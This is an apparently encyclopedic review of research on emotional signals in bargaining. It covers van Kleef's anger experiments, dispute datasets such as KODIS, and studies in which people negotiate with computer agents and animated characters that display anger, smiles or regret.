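# Emotional signalling by AI systems in adversarial bargaining and conflict

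## What is an emotional signal in bargaining, and what could a machine do with one?

An emotional signal in bargaining is a show of anger, warmth, regret or some other emotion that changes what the other side believes about the sender's aims, limits or next move. Suppose a man asks $500 for a used bicycle, and a woman who wants it replies, "Five hundred? You are wasting my time." He had planned to ask for $480 next, but her reply leads him to ask for $430, even though she has made no counter-offer and revealed nothing about her budget. Psychologists and economists have studied such exchanges between people for decades, and computer scientists now ask whether software could take part in them, on either side.

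### Feeling, display and signal

In this exchange, the buyer's message is a display of anger whether or not she feels angry, since most readers would think she was annoyed. It becomes a signal when the seller revises his view of her and decides that she will pay less than he had thought or that she is about to leave. It remains only a display if he skims past it or puts it down to bad manners.

In *The Social Effects of Emotions*, van Kleef and Côté (2022) also distinguish feeling from display, defining an emotional expression as a public display that suggests an emotion but may not correspond to one. They note that people intensify or tone down their displays to suit their goals. Theorists still disagree about what facial expressions reveal. Paul Ekman's followers regard them as involuntary readouts of an inner state, while Alan Fridlund regards them as social tools, so that a smile signals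 a wish for company whether or not the person is happy. Van Kleef and Côté argue that this disagreement matters little for studying the effects of expressions, because observers draw information from the display either way. They also find that displays have similar social effects in a face, a voice, a posture, a text or an emoji, which matters for agents that can only type.

Scarantino (2018), in *Emotional Expressions as Speech Act Analogs*, argues that someone who displays an emotion also describes the world, pushes the other person towards some action and commits to a course of conduct. He is mainly concerned with faces and bodies but extends the account to words. The buyer does all of this in seven words: she shows annoyance, presents the price as unreasonable, presses the seller to lower it and hints that she will leave if he does not. Displays are linked to what follows only by probability.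 Anger makes an attack more likely but does not guarantee one, and that is enough to make it worth noticing. Nothing ensures that the same link holds in a machine, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to believe what the machine displays.

*Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) explains how the seller gets from an angry sentence to a belief about price. When something happens, a person judges how it bears on her goals, who caused it and whether she can do anything about it. These judgements, which psychologists call appraisals, produce an emotion, and the emotion shows. On this account, a person gets angry when someone else causes an event that blocks her goal and she has the power to deal with it. An observer can work backwards from the emotion to the appraisals, which is called reverse appraisal. The seller sees that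 the buyer became angry after he named his price, and concludes that the price stands in her way, that she blames him for it and that she thinks she can do something about it. Had she sounded sad, he might have concluded that she wanted the bicycle and could not afford it. Gratch and de Melo point out that people may reason this way even if appraisal theory is wrong about where emotions come from, because they may be relying on folk beliefs about how emotion works.

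A display of emotion can also affect the bargain without signalling anything. The seller may catch the buyer's irritation, or take a dislike to her, and become firmer on price without forming any new belief about her limits. Van Kleef and Côté treat such reactions as a second path from display to behaviour.

The sender doesn't need to feel an emotion to signal it. A program that can write the buyer's sentence can display the emotion, and the display becomes a signal if it changes the seller's mind about the program's limits. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models haggle with each other in various emotional manners, and they state that they "do not assume that language models experience emotions". To make a model act angry, they put an instruction in its prompt, the text that tells it how to behave.

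Feeling also matters less than one might expect when a machine reads emotional signals rather than sends them. Amazon has advertised its Rekognition software as able to detect emotions such as happiness or sadness, but Gratch (2021), in *The field of Affective Computing*, found a narrower description deep in the documentation, which refers to emotions that appear to be on the face. The software predicts what an onlooker would think a person is expressing. People smile out of politeness, surprise and even frustration, so its label is weak evidence of what anyone feels. This is less of a problem for a bargainer than it sounds, because a seller needs to know how much the buyer will pay, not whether she is really upset.

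An artificial agent would need up to three capacities to use emotion in a bargain:

- reading an opponent's display, which means recognising that a message is angry and working out what the anger implies;
- predicting what a display of its own would do, for instance whether a complaint would bring a better offer or end the talks;
- choosing a display and sending it, in words, a voice or an animated face.

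An agent can have one of these without the others. Software can label angry messages without being able to answer them. The agents in *Deal Me Maybe* keep up one emotion throughout because they are instructed to, which requires no prediction. Prediction is hard because the effect of a display depends on what came before it. In Gratch's example, a player who smiles after helping a partner seems friendly, but the same smile after harming the partner suggests that more harm is coming.

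### The terms of a bargain

Emotional signals can affect bargaining because each side usually hides its limits. Suppose the buyer could get a similar bicycle across town for $450. This is her outside option, what she can fall back on if the talks fail. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) describes an economist who bargains over a salary with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. An outside option helps set a party's reservation value, the worst terms it will accept rather than have no deal. If we ignore the trouble of crossing town, the buyer's reservation value is $450. A shop has offered the seller $380, so his is $380.

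Any price between $380 and $450 leaves both of them better off than no deal. Negotiation scholars call this range the zone of possible agreement, and Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, explains that the two sides' alternatives determine whether it exists and where it lies. If the shop were offering $470, there would be no range. The talks should then end without agreement, which is called an impasse, and neither side would have made a mistake.

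A concession is a move from one's earlier demand towards the other side's, so the seller concedes $70 when he lowers his price from $500 to $430. He does not know that the buyer would pay up to $450. Her message led him to guess a lower limit, which may have cost him $20.

Having an alternative does not always help a bargainer. Economic models had often let each side's outside option shift the predicted price, whether or not anyone would use it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared this approach with a strategic analysis in which the option matters only if the bargainer would leave to take it. If a buyer and seller are already heading for $415, another bicycle at $450 does not affect the price, but one at $400 does. The strategic prediction did well in their experiment. Anger is relevant here because it makes a buyer look willing to leave.

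The seller must still decide whether to believe her. The buyer's typed complaint is cheap talk, which means she loses nothing by sending it and it doesn't commit her to anything. A costly signal carries information because people who send it falsely lose more by sending it than people who send it truthfully. Gratch and de Melo observe that people tend to regard words as especially easy to fake and faces as more honest, although people can also fake a convincing smile.

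### Deals and disputes

The bicycle buyer can walk away and lose little, but people in a dispute often can't. A dispute is a conflict over a claim that one party makes and the other rejects. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) contrasts disputes with deal-making. People making a deal look forward to a gain, and can try another car dealer if the first disappoints them. Disputants look back on a relationship that has gone wrong, and have to manage the cost of ending it. They get angrier, their positions harden, and they stop haggling and start appealing to their rights or threatening to sue. Anger that might win a concession in a deal is therefore more likely to provoke retaliation in a dispute.

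KODIS is a collection of staged disputes held over text chat, with participants from more than 75 countries. One person played a buyer who had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong item. The other played a seller who insisted the listing had named no player. Each side believed the other had posted a damaging review. They could settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or walk away. In one conversation, the buyer first demanded the removal of the seller's review. The seller eventually offered to remove it if the buyer's review came down too. The buyer swore, and the seller replied with "liar" and "thief". The seller still formally submitted the offer, and the buyer walked away.

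About 18% of the KODIS disputes between people ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, an earlier collection in which pairs bargained over supplies for a camping trip. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) compared the KODIS disputes by how much frustration participants reported. In the quarter of conversations where participants reported the most, 33% failed, against 6% where they reported the least.

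These figures fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of anger. The two collections differ in their scenarios as well as in the kind of conflict, and the KODIS participants rated their frustration after they knew how the quarrel had ended. They were also anonymous strangers acting out a grievance. Real disputants, who may have to go on living or trading with each other, could be angrier or more careful. Still, the difference is large enough to matter to anyone building an agent, because a program that had learned from haggling that anger helps could wrongly apply that lesson to an argument about a refund.

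### From bare offers to ordinary language

The earliest negotiating programs exchanged offers and promises. Lin and Kraus (2010), in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, trace them back to Diplomat, a program from the late 1980s that played the board game Diplomacy against people. It estimated its rivals' personality traits, such as their attitude to risk, to judge whether they would keep their word. Most human players could not tell which opponent was the program. In Kasbah, a virtual marketplace of the 1990s, software agents haggled on behalf of buyers and sellers. In 2001 Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiation*, described the minimum a negotiating agent needed, which was the ability to make proposals and respond to them. They observed that most models of the time stopped at proposals, comments on proposals and counter-proposals, and they wanted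 agents to argue as well, with threats, rewards and appeals. Nine years later Lin and Kraus were still asking for much the same thing, because many researchers allowed their agents only offers and counter-offers.

Work on emotion in automated bargaining draws on two earlier lines of research. Affective computing, which Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s, builds systems that recognise, model and simulate emotion. Negotiation research had mostly considered how a person's mood impedes their own thinking, until Morris and Keltner, in *How Emotions Work*, proposed treating emotions as a form of communication between the parties. Researchers applied both ideas to virtual humans, animated characters that hold conversations. In one training exercise, the trainee had to persuade a virtual doctor to move his clinic out of a war zone. Around 2017, *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* still described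 truly autonomous negotiators as rare in real applications. Researchers also needed richer data, because negotiations without free text leave little room for persuasion or for emotion in a person's own words. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) used the CaSiNo conversations for this reason. Large language models then allowed the agents themselves to bargain in ordinary sentences, and so to complain, flatter or apologise. In *Deal Me Maybe*, a buyer with a hidden budget and a seller with a hidden cost negotiate over 350 products, from groceries to real estate, each in one of six emotional conditions. Other researchers still work with facial expressions, and *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes recent systems that build them directly into their bargaining strategies.

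## When does anger win concessions between people?

The bicycle seller lowered his price by $70 after one angry sentence, but he could as easily have refused. Anger spreads from person to person, and angry negotiators tend to demand more and concede less, so a buyer's anger might only make the seller angry and stubborn. In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead tested whether people concede more or less to an angry opponent. Many later researchers borrowed their method, and critics of the field mostly object to that method.

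### The 2004 experiments

Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the experiments in full. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam sat in separate cubicles and negotiated by computer over a consignment of mobile phones. Each played the seller and had to agree on a price, a warranty period and the length of a service contract. A chart showed what each outcome was worth to the seller, up to 760 points in total, but not what it was worth to the buyer. More points meant more tickets in a lottery for about $40, but only sellers who reached an agreement could enter, so they had reason both to push for more and to avoid an impasse.

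The buyer was a computer program that made the same series of offers to every seller. The first offer was worth 110 points to the seller, and the offers rose to 285 points by round six. After rounds one, three and five, the seller waited about a minute and a half and then read a note in which the buyer supposedly explained the next offer. The first note began "This offer makes me really angry" in the angry condition and "I am happy with this offer" in the happy condition. A third group saw only the intended offer. Van Kleef added typing errors to make the notes look human.

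Sellers demanded 490 points on average from the angry buyer, 540 from the unemotional one and 553 from the happy one. Between the first and last rounds, they lowered their demands by 210, 173 and 122 points respectively. Compared with showing no emotion, anger increased concessions by 37 points and happiness reduced them by 51. By that measure, hiding happiness helped the buyer more than showing anger. Sellers who faced the angry buyer became angrier themselves and formed a much worse impression of the buyer, but they still conceded more.

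To find out why, Van Kleef ran a second experiment with 103 students. He varied how much the buyer conceded in each round and asked sellers to estimate the toughest terms the buyer would insist on, from 1 (a low limit) to 15 (a high limit).

| Buyer's concessions | Estimated limit: angry buyer | Estimated limit: happy buyer | Points conceded to angry buyer | Points conceded to happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
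| Small | 8.98 | 7.17 | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 8.38 | 8.06 | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 7.50 | 7.38 | 208 | 166 |

When the buyer barely moved, sellers took anger as evidence of a high limit and conceded more than three times as much to an angry buyer as to a happy one. When the buyer was conceding freely, a deal already looked likely, and the buyer's emotion made no reliable difference. Negotiation researchers call this search for the other side's limit "tracking", and it explains only part of the effect. When the buyer made small concessions, controlling for the seller's estimate of the limit reduced the standardised effect of emotion on concessions from 0.57 to 0.34. When the buyer made moderate concessions, sellers conceded more to the angry buyer without rating that buyer's limit reliably higher. The experiment also had no unemotional buyer, so some of the difference between angry and happy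 buyers may come from happiness.

The participants were bargaining with a computer that they believed was a person. Experiments with openly artificial opponents came later. Van Kleef stopped the talks after six rounds partly because few participants suspect a computer before then, but many do soon afterwards. He also told sellers that the buyer did not know they would see the notes, so they thought the anger was private and the buyer had no reason to fake it.

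This second detail matters a great deal, as a third experiment with 77 students showed. Sellers saw the private notes and also received messages that the buyer knowingly sent. When the messages were happy, demands averaged 465 points if the private notes were angry, the lowest of any combination, and 541 if they were happy. When the messages were angry, the private notes made no reliable difference, and demands averaged 532 points if the notes were angry and 522 if they were happy. Buyers whose notes and messages were both angry therefore did little better than buyers whose notes and messages were both happy.

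Van Kleef's explanation is that angry messages frightened sellers, and that fear distracted them from the private notes. Sellers who received angry messages did report more fear. He also considered whether sellers dismissed open anger as a ploy, but thought this could not explain why a buyer who felt and showed anger won less than one who felt angry but acted happy. Whichever explanation is right, these results do not fully support the popular lesson that negotiators should display anger, because sellers conceded most to anger they believed they had overheard.

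### Inference and feeling

Van Kleef later developed the idea into a general theory called emotions as social information. In this theory, a display of emotion affects observers' behaviour through the inferences they draw from it and through their own emotional reactions. Inference tends to favour conceding to an angry opponent, while emotional reaction tends to favour resisting. Van Kleef and Côté say inference has more influence when the observer has the time and motivation to think and considers the display appropriate, and emotional reaction has more influence otherwise.

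The evidence on how time to think affects concessions only partly fits the theory. Negotiators with plenty of time conceded more to angry opponents than to happy ones, as the theory predicts. Those under time pressure conceded about equally to both, whereas the theory predicts that their feelings would take over and they would concede less to angry opponents.

There is stronger evidence that anger wins more when people consider it appropriate. Van Kleef and Côté describe an experiment in which anger won larger concessions than a neutral manner when no rule forbade it, but provoked retaliation when a rule did. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, European American negotiators conceded more to an angry opponent than to one who showed no anger, while Asian and Asian American negotiators conceded less. When the researchers made it explicit that anger was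 appropriate, Asian and Asian American negotiators also conceded more to the angry opponent, which suggests that the groups responded differently because of their norms about showing anger. In another experiment that van Kleef and Côté review, moderate anger won more than no anger, but people found intense anger inappropriate and it won less.

Steinel, van Kleef and Harinck (2008), in *Are you talking to me?!*, tried to reconcile the 2004 results with studies that had found the opposite. In one, people were less likely to concede or close a deal when their partner displayed negative rather than positive emotion, including in a face-to-face dispute. Steinel and his co-authors suspected that the effect of anger depended on its target. They repeated the mobile phone negotiation with 87 students at Leiden University and changed a word or two in each note, so that some sellers read "This offer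 makes me really angry" and others read "This person makes me really angry".

In a study by Steinel and colleagues, sellers demanded 499 points from a buyer who was angry about the offer and 571 from one who was happy about it. When the emotion was directed at the seller personally, they demanded 582 from an angry buyer and 528 from a happy one. Anger at the offer raised the seller's estimate of the buyer's limit, and that estimate fully accounted for the lower demands. Anger at the seller had no reliable effect on the estimate, presumably because sellers can learn little from an insult about what the buyer will pay. The study had no unemotional group, so it could not show how much of the difference when emotions were personal came from anger hurting the buyer and how much came from warmth helping.

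The theory can explain almost any result if researchers decide afterwards that a display was inappropriate or that the observer wasn't thinking. It is more convincing when they vary these conditions in advance, as in the experiments on norms and on the target of anger, or when they measure the two routes separately. *Opening the Black Box of Emotion Expression*, a 2026 conference paper by Xiao, Li and Gonzalez Jimenez, measured the routes separately in an online experiment with 800 participants. It recorded what people offered, how altruistic they were towards the other side, what they believed about the other side's reservation price, and how they dealt with uncertainty about that price.

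Anger did not change offers on average because two effects cancelled out. It raised the reservation price that people expected, which should have led to better offers, but it also lowered their altruism, which should have led to worse ones. Anger also made the reservation price seem less ambiguous, especially when a man expressed the anger. In the terms Xiao and colleagues use, anger changed beliefs, tastes and attitudes to uncertainty. A researcher who recorded only the offers would have missed these changes. The result also suggests that small features of a setting, such as how much the receiver stands to lose if talks fail, may influence which effect is stronger.

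### When the receiver can ignore the anger

Someone may believe that an angry opponent has a high limit and still refuse to meet it. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) studied the belief and the behaviour separately using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. In their first experiment, 114 students at Leiden each proposed a division of 100 chips, which were worth 10 euro cents each to the proposer and 5 to the responder. Before making an offer, the proposer filled in a questionnaire about bargaining and then read that the responder was either angry or happy about the answers. The experimenters again presented the emotion as private.

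Proposers offered 57.65 chips to angry responders and 53.67 to happy ones. They expected the angry responder to accept no less than about 57 chips and the happy one no less than about 51, and this expectation explained much of the difference in offers. Anger raised offers here even though it was about the proposer's general views and was expressed before any offer. The gain was modest, about four chips, nominally worth 20 cents to the responder.

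Van Dijk and colleagues then changed the game in two ways, and anger backfired in both. In one experiment, proposers could mislead the responder about what the chips were worth. They lied more to angry responders, which let them lower the responders' limits instead of offering more. The other experiment weakened the threat of rejection by adapting a version of the game in which a rejected offer shrinks instead of vanishing. If it shrinks by only 10%, a player who would have received 50 chips still gets 45, and the proposer has little to fear from an angry responder. Proposers in all three experiments thought angry responders had higher limits, but they accommodated those limits only when they had to.

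For the same reason, the effect of anger depends on the other person's outside options. The bicycle seller has a shop's offer of $380, so he loses money if the buyer walks away from a deal at $430. If the shop had offered $440, he could believe that she was furious and still let her go. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* cites experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006) as showing that anger wins no concessions from someone with a strong alternative. In several studies that van Kleef and Côté review, negotiators with less power also responded more strongly to anger than those with more.

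Receivers who can choose their partners can also exclude an angry negotiator instead of conceding. When several parties negotiated to form a coalition, those who expressed anger got a larger share if they were included, but the others disliked them and were less likely to include them. Experiments that give each person only one possible partner won't detect this exclusion.

### Faked anger

A negotiator who displays anger as a tactic often doesn't feel it. Psychologists distinguish surface acting, in which a person displays an emotion without changing what they feel, from deep acting, in which the person works up the feeling first. Van Kleef and Côté cite evidence, including Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), that people trust and cooperate with a counterpart less when the counterpart's anger looks inauthentic. Jang and Bottom go further and say that anger wins concessions only when the receiver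 believes it is sincere. A negotiator who fakes anger therefore has to avoid detection, but the 2004 experiments removed that difficulty by presenting the buyer's anger as private.

Faking anger can do damage later even when it brings no immediate penalty. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which feigned anger brought little benefit during the negotiation and a considerable, lasting disadvantage afterwards. In this effect, called blowback, one person's pretended anger provokes real anger and reduces both sides' trust in each other. The harm appears when the parties have to carry out the agreement or deal with each other again.

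Jang and Bottom think most earlier experiments could not have detected such harm, though they accept that the basic finding has replicated consistently in bargains that mix cooperation with competition. They calculate from Adam and Brett's review of 142 studies that 85% used a computer program or an experimenter's accomplice as one of the parties. Only 6% tied participants' pay directly to the result of the bargain, and only 20% included any interaction afterwards. Low stakes could inflate the effect of anger, since a student who gives up a few nearly worthless points also gets some relief from an unpleasant opponent, while someone who stands to lose real money might tolerate the anger rather than concede.

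To test this, they had pairs of people negotiate a software contract by instant message, with every 1,000 points worth a dollar in cash. They told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and paid up to $2.50 extra to buyers whose partners rated the performance as convincing. After agreeing the main terms, the pairs negotiated payment for the work. The seller then chose how much to spend on the work, and the buyer never learned the amount. Spending more raised the chance of a good product from 50% to as much as 80%.

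Buyers told to show anger earned about four cents less from the first deal than neutral buyers, a difference well within chance. Buyers whose anger was more obvious did no better in that deal either, which suggests that feeble anger may not explain the result. Many of the angry buyers were half-hearted, however, and 11 of the 37 whose ratings the researchers report earned no bonus.

The evidence of later damage is weaker than Jang and Bottom's discussion suggests. Sellers who saw more anger in the buyer thought the buyer less benevolent, and sellers who thought the buyer less benevolent spent less on the work. But the researchers randomly assigned only the instruction to act angry, which had no reliable effect on spending through these perceptions. Sellers who disliked their deal for other reasons might have both seen more anger in the buyer and spent less. With only 66 pairs left in the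 analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Jang and Bottom also found that people find it unpleasant to fake anger. They asked 125 business students to choose repeatedly between hypothetical negotiations that differed in the points on offer and in whether the student would send or receive angry messages. From these choices they estimated that receiving an angry message was as bad as losing about 11,500 points, and sending one as bad as losing about 26,800. The most a student could earn in the negotiation was 15,000. The exact figures mean little because no one had to send anything, but the reluctance is consistent with other work. *Anger and Moral Emotions in Negotiation* reports three studies in which strategic anger, written or spoken, hurt the people who expressed it. *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust* (2019) describes negotiators who felt guilty and less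 trusted after using anger, and who tried to relieve those feelings while carrying out the agreement. A program without feelings would not have these reasons to hold back or make amends.

### Meeting the same opponent again

*Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation* (Van Kleef and De Dreu, 2010) found that people demanded less from a buyer who had been angry with them in an earlier negotiation, whereas the blowback studies suggest that people punish anger later. In the experiment, 74 students negotiated twice, first with an angry or unemotional buyer and then with an unemotional one. Students who met the same buyer again demanded 32 of a possible 50 points if that buyer had been angry before, and 38 if not. Students who met a new buyer demanded about 36 in either case. The students had concluded that the angry buyer was tough, and they still believed this in the second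 negotiation even though they liked the buyer less.

These students also faced a scripted opponent, and they could neither refuse to deal with the buyer nor harm the buyer in secret. They could retaliate only by demanding more, which risked an impasse. Jang and Bottom's sellers, by contrast, could quietly cut their spending, and van Dijk's proposers lied. In an experiment that van Kleef and Côté describe, people who had conceded to an angry counterpart later secretly assigned that counterpart unappealing tasks. Plausibly, people give way to anger when open resistance would leave them worse off, and retaliate when they can do so secretly. If so, anger is safest for the sender in a one-off sale with terms that are easy to check, and riskiest in a contract that relies on the other side's goodwill. This remains a guess, because no experiment described here varied the chance of hidden retaliation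 while holding everything else constant.

Van Kleef and De Dreu also tested whether an angry negotiator could repair the damage by apologising. An apology improved the other side's impression of the negotiator and made them more willing to negotiate again. In their demands, people who generally care about joint outcomes became more cooperative, while those who care mainly about their own became more competitive. In earlier experiments, expressions of guilt or regret had also backfired. The other side inferred that the negotiator had already claimed too much, and conceded less.

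## Do people respond to anger and smiles from a machine?

The sellers in van Kleef's experiments conceded to a computer program that they believed was an angry person. Had they known it was a program, they might have ignored the anger, reasoning that a program doesn't get angry, or they might have conceded anyway. According to the "computers as social actors" theory, which Clifford Nass and others developed in the 1990s, people respond without thinking to any machine that gives social cues, much as they would to a person. An angry program should then win about as much as an angry person. Jim Blascovich and other psychologists argued instead that a virtual character has more influence when people believe a human controls it, which implies that an angry program should win less than an angry person.

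### The 2011 experiment

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (2011), repeated the mobile phone negotiation but told participants that their opponents were computer agents. They recruited 150 people, nearly all students, through a business school. Participants again bargained over three issues for points that improved their chances in a lottery, this time for $100, and every agent made the same six offers as van Kleef's program.

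The agents differed only in their displays, which came three seconds after the seller's offer in rounds one, three and five. The angry agent either typed a complaint, the first of which began "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off", or scowled from an animated face. The happy agent typed that it was pleased or smiled, and the control agent typed a neutral line or kept a blank face. The agent made its counter-offer five seconds later. Van Kleef's main experiments had presented the buyer's anger as private, but here the agent aimed its displays openly at the seller. The researchers timed the displays to follow the offer so that sellers would think the anger was about the offer and not about them, a distinction that had mattered in the work of Steinel and colleagues. On average, sellers read it that way.

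The researchers then measured how many points each seller's demand fell between the first round and the last.

| Agent's display | Points conceded, text | Points conceded, face | Points conceded, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 180 | 128 | 151 |
| None (control) | 111 | 91 | 100 |
| Happy | 44 | 55 | 48 |

Sellers conceded about three times as much to the angry agent as to the happy one, a statistically significant difference (p < .01). Neither agent differed significantly from the control (p = .159 for anger and .157 for happiness). The averages fall in the same order as in the 2004 experiment, and de Melo and colleagues conclude that the effects seen between people also occur with computers. But their experiment does not show that a program gains by acting angry instead of staying neutral. Some or all of the difference could have arisen because sellers conceded less to the happy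 agent when it seemed satisfied.

Text and faces had similar effects, with no significant difference in the average concession (p = .383) or in the influence of emotion (p = .550). But each group had only 16 to 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers also left 24 people out of the analysis because they had settled before round six. Van Kleef had used the same rule, arguing that such people are probably not taking the task seriously. But the agent's display may have made some of them settle. Each group started with 24 to 27 people, but the happy-text group ended with 24, the angry-text group with 18 and the happy-face group with 16. If angry messages drove some sellers to give in quickly, the rule removed the people on whom anger had worked best. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

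Some of the displays were also weak. Sellers rated the smiling agent's happiness at only 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.15 for the blank face. They rated the control agents' anger at nearly 4, about midway between their ratings for the happy and angry agents. An opponent that makes stingy offers may seem annoyed whatever its expression, which would make it harder to tell an angry agent from a neutral one.

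A larger experiment from the same year found no effect of anger on concessions. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (2011), Antos, De Melo and colleagues had 88 people play 1,056 short games in which they divided virtual coins with computer agents. Some agents always smiled, some always scowled, and others changed expression in response to the offer or showed no emotion. The agents' bargaining strategies also varied, from keeping nearly everything to reciprocating the person's concessions. The strategy strongly affected how fast people conceded, while the agent's expression made hardly any difference.

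Antos and colleagues suggest that the faces added no information because their agents' strategies were so predictable. This is plausible, but de Melo's agents were just as scripted. Another possible reason is that each of Antos's participants played twelve games and had time to learn that a scowl changed nothing, while each of de Melo's sellers had only one real negotiation with an agent.

The faces did influence which agents people wanted to deal with later. After every three games, participants chose one of their three opponents as a partner in a new game, in which they could entrust it with some of their winnings. Among agents that reciprocated concessions, people chose smiling ones 25 percentage points more often than angry ones. Among selfish agents, they preferred angry ones by the same margin. They seem to have trusted an agent more when its face matched its behavior. An agent that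 shows anger could therefore lose future business even when the anger doesn't affect the current deal.

### The same smile after different moves

De Melo's group also studied emotional displays in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each secretly choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player earns 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a player who considers cooperating has good reason to look for clues to the other's intentions.

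In the first experiment of *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 people play 25 rounds with an animated character called Ethan. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the person's previous choice (tit-for-tat). For half the participants, he smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after defecting when the person had cooperated. For the other half, he showed regret after mutual cooperation and smiled after defecting when the person had cooperated. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second, although both versions used the same strategy and the same expressions.

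The follow-up experiments support only half of the conclusion that a smile helps after cooperation and hurts after exploitation. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine one round with Ethan, watch his reaction and rate from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next.

| What had just happened | Ethan's expression | Rating with the expression | Rating with no expression |
|---|---|---|---|
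| Both cooperated | Smile | 4.93 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated | Regret | 2.90 | 3.98 |
| Ethan exploited the person | Smile | 2.67 | 2.91 |
| Ethan exploited the person | Regret | 4.63 | 3.21 |

A smile after exploitation made no significant difference compared with a blank face, and an experiment with 1,256 people gave the same result. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people already assumed Ethan was pleased with himself, or that their expectations were too low to fall much further. A gloating smile does worse than regret, but these experiments do not show that it does worse than a blank face.

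They also replaced some of the faces with typed statements of the judgement behind the emotion. After exploiting the person, Ethan might write, "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it." This raised the rating to 5.02, at least as much as the regretful face did. This supports the theory of reverse appraisal, since people drew the same conclusion from the judgement alone. It also suggests that an agent without a face could get a similar effect by typing what it thinks of the outcome. However, both findings come from people imagining a game rather than playing one for points.

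Showing regret helped Ethan, although it had backfired in the earlier bargaining experiments. This may be because people in a repeated dilemma take regret as a sign that the other player will behave better next time, while people negotiating over price take it as a sign that they can still win more.

### When the moves contradict the face

An agent's displays may achieve little if its conduct contradicts them. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, had 321 people play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of two strategies. A generous opponent always cooperated after the person cooperated, and sometimes did so after the person defected. An extortionate opponent never cooperated after a defection, and cooperated only 69% of the time after mutual cooperation. Against this strategy, people earn the most by cooperating,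 but the extortionist earns more than they do. Each opponent displayed either the cooperative or the competitive pattern of smiles and regret. Participants believed they were playing with other people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about machines.

Cooperative displays increased cooperation with the generous opponent (p = .003) but made no significant difference with the extortionate one (p = .447). Overall, the generous strategy raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 10 for cooperative displays. Participants also found the cooperative displays less genuine when they came from the extortionate opponent, which may be why they ignored them.

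The evidence that extortion cancels the effect of the displays is weaker than it looks. The standard test of whether the displays' effect differed between the two strategies fell just short of significance (p = .068). De Melo and Terada also report a result with p below .001, but that comes from testing whether cooperation was higher with the generous, friendly opponent than in the other three conditions. The large effect of generosity alone could produce that result.

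Other experiments suggest that people weigh an agent's emotional displays against its conduct. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions*, an agent's expressions strongly affected how participants said they felt, while its earlier moves strongly affected what they did. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2021), in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, found that cooperation depended on the opponent's initial reputation, past behaviour and expressions. If an agent apologises warmly for a low offer and then repeats the offer, the apology will probably have little effect.

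### Does it matter if people know it is a machine?

The early experiments left some doubt about what participants thought they were facing. De Melo's group reported in 2011 that it had told sellers explicitly they were facing a computer, but later acknowledged that giving agents names such as Ethan had made this ambiguous. For *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale addressed the problem by telling some people that they were negotiating with a "computer agent" and others that an anonymous participant was controlling the face on the screen. Everyone actually faced the same program. They reused the mobile phone task, with an angry or neutral face, and analysed data from 72 people.

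| What participants believed | Points conceded to angry face | Points conceded to neutral face | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent was a computer | 167 | 157 | .837 |
| The opponent was a person | 287 | 102 | .003 |

People conceded much more to an angry face than to a neutral one when they thought they were facing a person, but hardly any more when they thought it was a computer. This is the most direct evidence that an openly artificial negotiator gains little from anger, but the published statistics imply that only about 12 participants faced an angry "person". De Melo and colleagues tested the effect of anger separately for each belief and did not report whether the two effects differed significantly. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that they did, by about 2.4 standard errors. Part of that difference arises because people conceded more to a neutral computer than to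 a neutral person.

The same publication describes a less convincing prisoner's dilemma experiment. People who thought they were playing with a person cooperated in 73% of rounds when the displays were cooperative and 55% when they were competitive, a significant difference. The figures for people who thought they were playing with a computer were 64% and 54%, which did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that believing the partner was a person or a computer had a powerful effect. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. In a fuller report of the same data, *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested the difference between the groups directly and found that it was not significant (p = .486).

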